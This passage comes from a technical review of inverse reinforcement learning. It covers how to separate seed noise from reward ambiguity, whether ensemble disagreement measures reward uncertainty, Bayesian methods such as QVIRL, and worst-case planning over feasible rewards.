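Researchers can also vary the sources of randomness one at a time, but the separate results are hard to add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used this approach to study a language model's loss, with five models per condition, and *The FID Lottery* (2026) used it to study a score of image quality.

| Study | What differed between runs | Standard deviation | Share of full variance |
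|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | Both sources | 0.0082 | 100% |
| | Starting weights | 0.0076 | 86% |
| | Data order | 0.0072 | 77% |
| *The FID Lottery* | All three sources | 0.438 | 100% |
| | Noise added during training | 0.336 | 59% |
| | Starting weights | 0.294 | 45% |
| | Data order | 0.221 | 25% |
| | No seeds, only hardware effects | 0.047 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the sources interact. Varying only the starting weights measures their own effect plus their interaction with the data order, and varying only the data order counts that interaction again. For the language model, the figures imply about 23% for starting weights alone, 14% for data order alone and 63% for the interaction. These are rough estimates because each condition had five models.

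A crossed design avoids the double counting by training every combination. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) did this with initialisations and data orders. For deep IRL, four initialisations and four data orders would require 16 runs, which form 120 pairs. Of these pairs, 24 would share an initialisation, 24 a data order, and 72 neither. Adding four seeds for the environment's randomness would raise the number of runs to 64.

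If two runs with the same initialisation learn more similar rewards, on average, than two runs that share nothing, the learned rewards still depend on the starting weights. We would expect this if the demonstrations didn't fully determine the reward, but it could also mean that training stopped too early. If sharing an initialisation makes no difference, later randomness has removed the effect of the starting weights. The demonstrations could still be ambiguous in that case, because later noise could have moved the reward among equally good fits.

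Fixed seeds have a limited effect in an adversarial method. As soon as two policies differ, the same random numbers produce different transitions, so much of the variance will appear as interaction between noise sources. Some runs should repeat every seed exactly, to measure the effect of the hardware. This effect was small in *The FID Lottery*, but Diwan and colleagues warn that runs of their robot simulator can diverge even with a fixed seed, because the order of calculations on a graphics processor may change. Researchers should also repeat the comparison at several settings of the other sources, because interactions can distort the apparent effect of one source, according to *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024).

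### Changing the demonstrations

The learned reward can also vary with which demonstrations the researchers happened to collect, a source of variation separate from ambiguity and training noise. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends resampling the data, for example with a bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size with replacement. In IRL, the bootstrap should draw whole trajectories, because the steps within one aren't independent.

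Runs on different resamples will differ partly because of training noise, so the baseline should be runs that share their demonstrations and differ only in seed. If rewards are much less similar across resamples than across seeds, more demonstrations would probably help. However, a bootstrap exaggerates the effect of limited data when there are few demonstrations. A resample of 11 trajectories contains about seven different ones on average, so it may omit states that the full dataset covers and add ambiguity.

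Adding a second environment tests for ambiguity more directly. Researchers could train several runs on demonstrations from one environment and several on demonstrations from two, keeping the total number of demonstrations the same. If ambiguity causes the spread in learned rewards, the spread should be smaller with two environments. If it stays the same, noise is one explanation, but the second environment may also have been too similar to the first, or no environment may be able to resolve the remaining ambiguity. The second environment could also make training harder, which could increase the noise and hide a reduction in ambiguity.

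*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that rewards learned from several carefully chosen environments worked better under new dynamics than rewards learned from a single one. This fits the idea that the extra environments remove ambiguity, but the evidence comes from policy performance, which doesn't show whether rewards learned with different seeds agreed more closely.

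### Comparing checkpoints within a run

The test that takes the least compute needs only the reward networks saved as checkpoints during one run. If the late checkpoints are far apart, the reward was still changing when training stopped. If late checkpoints are close together but separate runs are far apart, each run has settled on a different reward. These rewards may fit the demonstrations equally well, or they may be local optima of different quality. Comparing how well they fit would help to distinguish these cases.

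Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other even when the reward is drifting slowly, so the comparison should cover a long stretch of training. A falling learning rate can also make the reward stop changing before it has converged. If the reward cycles, checkpoints saved exactly one cycle apart would look identical.

### What researchers have tested so far

The limited search found no deep IRL study that used a crossed design, compared rewards after resampling the demonstrations, or checked whether a second environment made seeds agree more closely. Cao and colleagues ran the last kind of test when they compared one and two policies, but they used a table of rewards and exact policies. Ovinnikov and colleagues scored retrained policies but didn't compare the rewards.

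Kim and colleagues came closest to testing fit. On new episodes of the crossing game, SC-AIRL's likelihoods barely changed between seeds, although its rewards differed noticeably. This looks more like ambiguity than poor fitting. But the likelihoods come from policies trained together with the reward, and averaging over participants could hide fitting errors for individuals.

### Can the two causes be fully separated?

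One objection to all these tests is that noise and ambiguity act together. When the loss doesn't penalise a change in the reward, noise can freely move the reward in that direction. The resulting spread depends on both causes, because identical random draws would eliminate it and more informative demonstrations would reduce it.

Suppose each update moves a number in the reward by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the loss also pulls the number 1% of the way back to its best value at every step, the number's standard deviation settles at about 0.07. Without this pull, it reaches 1 after 10,000 steps, about 14 times as large, and keeps growing, reaching 2 after 40,000.

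The results of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest one way this could happen. Their loss is the best return possible under the reward, including the entropy bonus, minus the demonstrator's average return. When the reward changes in an ambiguous direction, both terms change at the same rate on average, so the loss stays the same. In a small batch of demonstrations, chance differences in starting states or transitions can make the rates unequal. Each update then shifts the reward slightly in that direction, and the loss does not correct the shift. Weight sharing in a neural network is another possible cause, because an update that improves the reward in visited states also changes it in unvisited ones.

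The objection doesn't hold for every kind of training. If the three rewards in the example are separate numbers and training uses plain gradient descent, the updates to them always add up to zero, so their average never changes, however noisy the batches are. A run that starts with an average of 4 can reach (5, 4, 3), and a run that starts with an average of 1 can reach (2, 1, 0). The difference of 3 between each pair of rewards comes only from the initialisation.

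Researchers can still measure how much of the spread lies in directions that the demonstrations determine and how much lies in directions they leave open. If the runs share their demonstrations, the first part comes from training noise. The second part depends on both noise and ambiguity, so any percentage split between the two would be arbitrary.

Even this division is not sharp in practice. If one of two actions has a reward 10 lower than the other, a softmax expert almost never chooses it. The loss then penalises a wrong reward for that action so weakly that plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would need roughly two million steps to correct most of a small error. After 100,000 steps, the error would look like ambiguity, although longer training on enough data would remove it.

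## Does disagreement between runs measure uncertainty about the reward?

Someone who has trained several reward models on the same demonstrations can put the spread to use. One proposal is to average the models and treat their disagreement about a transition as uncertainty about its reward. Researchers call such a group of models an *ensemble*. With n models R₁ to Rₙ, the average reward m and the uncertainty u for a transition x are

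m(x) = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(x) and u(x) = √(Σ (Rᵢ(x) − m(x))² / (n − 1)).

*RewardUQ* (2026) uses these formulas for reward models that score a language model's answers. In IRL, a cautious program could avoid transitions with a large u, or a researcher could collect more demonstrations there. Both uses assume that u is large where the average reward is wrong.

### What averaging removes

Suppose each of n standardised rewards correlates at r with the true reward and at c with each of the others. The covariance between their average and the true reward is r, and the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The average therefore correlates with the true reward at

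r√(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

The table applies this to five models with r = 0.6. Disagreement and error are root mean squares over the coverage distribution.

| Correlation between models, c | Correlation of the average with the true reward | Disagreement | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

If the models' errors are independent, two models correlate only because each correlates with the true reward, so c = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Averaging enough models would then cancel the errors and bring the average's correlation with the true reward close to 1. If c = 0.8, the models share most of their error and averaging doesn't remove the shared part, so that correlation would not exceed 0.67 however many models were averaged.

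In this case, the ensemble whose models disagree less is also less accurate. The individual models are all equally good, so models that disagree less must share more of their error. Someone who used the disagreement u to estimate the error would therefore trust the less accurate ensemble.

In Kim and colleagues' crossing game, SC-AIRL rewards from different seeds had a correlation of 0.798. If the formula holds for those uncorrected values, averaging the three runs would raise their correlation with the true reward by about 7%, and averaging any number of runs would raise it by at most 12%. An estimate of u from a few runs is also imprecise. With five models and normally distributed rewards, its standard error is about a third of the estimate.

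The formulas also need rewards with shaping and scale removed. The room-3 reward and the mistake penalty in the corridor differ by 1.9 for pressing "left" in room 3, so u would be large there even though the two rewards are equivalent. Averaging them is harmless, because the average of two shaped versions of a reward is another shaped version. More generally, if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under every model, it is also optimal under their average. But averaging doesn't ensure that the result is close to the true reward.

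Reward models for language have a simpler version of this problem, because each model can add its own constant to all the rewards for a prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that these constants make the median or minimum of several models' rewards meaningless. They add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each preference pair towards zero. EPIC's canonicalisation could serve a similar purpose in IRL.

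### Five networks instead of one

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Duan and colleagues compared single reward networks with averages of five networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample and normalised separately. The networks learned from preferences between pieces of behaviour, not from demonstrations. The environment was a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. After training, the researchers froze the learned reward and computed a new policy for it.

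With single networks, some new policies did much better than the policy trained alongside the reward, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With five-network averages, every new policy did at least as well as the policy trained alongside the reward. The ensemble hardly changed the performance of the policies trained alongside it.

McKinney and colleagues attribute the failures to the half of the environment that the data-collecting policies rarely entered. The preferences hardly constrained the reward there, and some networks gave cells in that half a spuriously high reward. If this was higher than any reward in the other half, the new policy headed for those cells.

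Averaging lowers these peaks, because independent networks rarely make the same large error in the same cell. As a rough example, suppose each network's errors in 200 outside cells are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error is then about 2.7 for a single network and 1.2 for the average of five independent networks. If the networks' errors correlate at 0.8, the largest error of the average is still about 2.5.

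The researchers used only the ensemble's mean, so the experiment supports averaging but doesn't test whether disagreement measures uncertainty. The task also suited averaging, which tends to give unfamiliar cells middling rewards, because the outside half, which the policies rarely visited, was in fact worse. An ensemble might not have helped if that half had contained the highest true reward.

The researchers also saw retraining fail on HalfCheetah. New policies did worse when the data-collecting policy had trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, possibly because the comparisons then covered mostly good behaviour. They used a single reward network in that task, so the evidence that an ensemble helps comes only from the grid world.

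### Weighting rewards by how well they fit

An ensemble gives each run one vote, however well it explains the demonstrations. Bayesian IRL, which dates from 2007, starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over rewards that expresses what the researcher believes before seeing any data. It then multiplies each reward's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations. The result, after normalisation, is the *posterior*:

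p(R | demonstrations) ∝ p(R) × Π [exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))].

The product is over the demonstrated steps, and the sum is over the actions a′ available in each state. Q is the optimal value of an action under R, and β describes how reliably the demonstrator chooses better actions.

The previous section's example with three actions shows the effect of the weights. The reward (2.4, 0.9, 0) fits worse than the true reward (2, 1, 0) by 0.024 nats per choice. Its likelihood is typically about 1/11 of the true reward's after 100 choices and about 1/160,000 after 500. The reward (5, 4, 3) always has the same likelihood as the true reward, so their relative probability depends only on the prior.

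A wide prior gives a posterior that stays wide wherever the demonstrations don't determine the reward. In an ensemble, each run's random starting point partly acts as the prior, as in Cao and colleagues' tabular experiment, although researchers don't choose it to express a belief about the reward.

### Do the stated intervals contain the true reward?

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compared stated uncertainty directly with the true reward. Their method, QVIRL, trains a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, along with the correlations between them. It then derives a distribution over rewards from the Q-values, much as IQ-Learn derives a single reward. The original Bayesian method was slow because it had to solve a new reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward, which QVIRL avoids.

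They tested it on 100 random 8 × 8 grid worlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. As a reference, they used ValueWalk, an earlier method that samples from the exact posterior but is practical only for small problems. They also tested AVRIL, a scalable 2021 method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. Each method's policy maximises the average return under that method's posterior. In the table, a return of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to the best policy for the true reward.

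| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −22.2 |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, even though the researchers had tuned its main setting on separate grids. That setting controls how tightly the rewards must match the Q-values, and it largely determines AVRIL's uncertainty estimates. On a 3 × 3 grid, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the reward's standard deviation to less than 0.001 in eight of the nine states. Lowering it to 0.1 left the reward distribution almost the same as the prior.

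QVIRL's good result came under favourable conditions. The researchers drew the true rewards from the same distribution they used as the prior, and they gave the method the demonstrator's actual β. Exact Bayesian intervals are guaranteed to be correct on average under those conditions, so the test shows that QVIRL's approximations work. It doesn't show that the intervals would be right for a person whose motives and mistakes follow a different pattern.

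A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also cover the true reward about 90% of the time. Comparison with ValueWalk's samples is a stricter test. The Wasserstein distance from those samples, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, was 0.486 for QVIRL and 1.704 for AVRIL.

Bajgar and colleagues also applied QVIRL to Lunar Lander, a driving simulation and two Atari games, where no exact posterior was available. They measured returns and how well the demonstrator's actions were predicted, but neither measure tests the uncertainty about the reward. In Pong, QVIRL and IQ-Learn earned almost the same return (19.7 and 20.0), but their log-likelihoods on new demonstrations were −2.09 and −12.43. IQ-Learn evidently played well but was far too confident about what the demonstrator would do.

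In these larger environments, QVIRL also needs a coefficient that sets the weight of the prior relative to the demonstrations. In the grid worlds, Bayes' theorem fixes that weight. A badly chosen coefficient could make the stated uncertainty too large or too small.

The researchers included an ensemble of IQ-Learn models among their baselines but left it out of the grid-world test of the intervals. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that checked whether disagreement in an ensemble of deep IRL rewards matches the rewards' actual error.

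### Agreement where the data say nothing

The main objection to using disagreement as a measure of uncertainty is that runs with the same architecture may learn similar rewards for transitions that no demonstration covers. A small u would then not show that the demonstrations determine the reward.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example with eleven data points between −1 and 1. The target is 0 at the first ten points and 5 at the last. An ensemble of small networks with different starting weights fits every point and has almost no disagreement anywhere, even far outside the data. Bootstrapping creates disagreement to the right of the data, because some resamples leave out the last point, but it has almost no effect to the left, because every resample has only zeros at that end.

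Larger models can have the same problem. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained language models with five seeds and fine-tuned each with five more, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. These reward models were nearly equally accurate on familiar data. But in two of the three tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

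The disagreement was useful up to a point. In a summarisation task with the largest of these models, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's answers 85.3% of the time. Answers chosen by an average of five reward models won 87.3% of the time if the five shared a pretraining seed and 90% if they didn't.

But the models also shared some errors, which averaging could not remove. When the researchers trained an assistant on the ensemble's reward, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Most of the individual models also rewarded lists. The researchers suggest that training pushed the assistant toward answers unlike those in the preference data, for which all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same direction.

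*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) measured the link between disagreement and error more directly and found only a weak correlation. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so good average predictions don't guarantee that disagreement will identify the bad predictions. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) still listed a match between variance and true uncertainty as a requirement for cautious training, rather than something an ensemble guarantees.

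*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) studied a method that trains several policies, rather than several reward functions, on the demonstrations and penalises a learner for going where the policies disagree. For one type of learner, the disagreement often stayed below the threshold for a penalty, so the learner received a positive reward almost everywhere.

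False agreement may be less common in deep IRL than in language models, because reward networks usually start from random weights instead of shared pretraining, and adversarial training exposes each network to different policy data. But disagreement could then overstate uncertainty about the reward, because noise and shaping would add to it. Evidence from language models can't show which of these errors is more common in IRL.

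### Making the models differ

One remedy is to vary the architecture, regulariser and learning method as well as the seed. The gain from using different pretraining seeds suggests that such variety helps. The changes may need to be large, though, because in the crossing game changing the method altered the rewards only slightly more than changing the seed did. A mixed ensemble also makes u harder to interpret, because one poor model can cause most of the disagreement.

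Another remedy is a *randomised prior*. Each model adds a fixed random network p to a trainable network g:

R(x) = g(x) + αp(x).

Training adjusts g until the sum fits the data. Where there are no data, training does little to make g cancel p, so the models remain different there. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) combined this design with bootstrapping in ensembles of 100 networks for ordinary prediction tasks. *RewardUQ* instead keeps the models different by penalizing each model for moving its weights far from their random starting values.

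The number α sets how strongly the models disagree about unfamiliar transitions. A larger α raises the estimated uncertainty even when the demonstrations stay the same, so the researcher has to justify the choice of α as they would a Bayesian prior.

Researchers could also search for disagreement deliberately, by training a new reward to fit the demonstrations as well as an existing one while differing from it as much as possible on plausible transitions that the demonstrations don't cover. Finding a very different reward that fit equally well would show that the demonstrations don't determine the reward. Failing to find one would not show that they do, because the optimiser might have missed it.

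### Planning for the worst reward that fits

For small problems, the search can be exact. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assign no probabilities to the rewards in the feasible set. They choose the answer x whose largest possible loss is smallest:

min over x of max over feasible R of Loss(R, x).

In their example, Alice attaches unknown values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much more return she gets from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The algorithm receives only one demonstration constraint and five comparisons consistent with her reward.

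It finds the two feasible rewards that give the extreme answers, −0.62 and 1.02. Their midpoint, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas the answer from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by 1.64. The range includes zero, so the data don't determine which policy Alice prefers. We couldn't have seen this from five training runs that all happened to give answers near 0.9.

The example has only three unknown numbers. For problems with very many states, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that no algorithm can learn the whole feasible set efficiently without further assumptions. They propose instead to score individual rewards by how far the demonstrator's return falls below the best policy's under that reward. In deep IRL, this score could help check the rewards that a search finds, but it would not reveal any that the search missed.

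A planner with a posterior over rewards can be cautious without giving every feasible reward equal weight. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses samples from a Bayesian posterior to bound how much return a policy might lose compared with the best one. Shaping changes reward values but not this loss, so measuring the loss avoids one fault of comparing reward values directly. An ensemble could produce a similar range of losses, but the range would not be a bound because it would lack the posterior's probabilities.

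Bajgar and colleagues tried cautious planning in their grid worlds by maximising the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the posterior. With exact samples from ValueWalk, this raised the return in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the average over the whole posterior from 112.1 to 107.7. With QVIRL, it raised the worst-case return only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the overall average from 106.4 to 89.6. Both gains are smaller than the standard errors. A cautious planner would have rejected the policy that was best for the true reward, which scored −4.1 in the worst cases because it didn't avoid states whose rewards the demonstrations had left uncertain.
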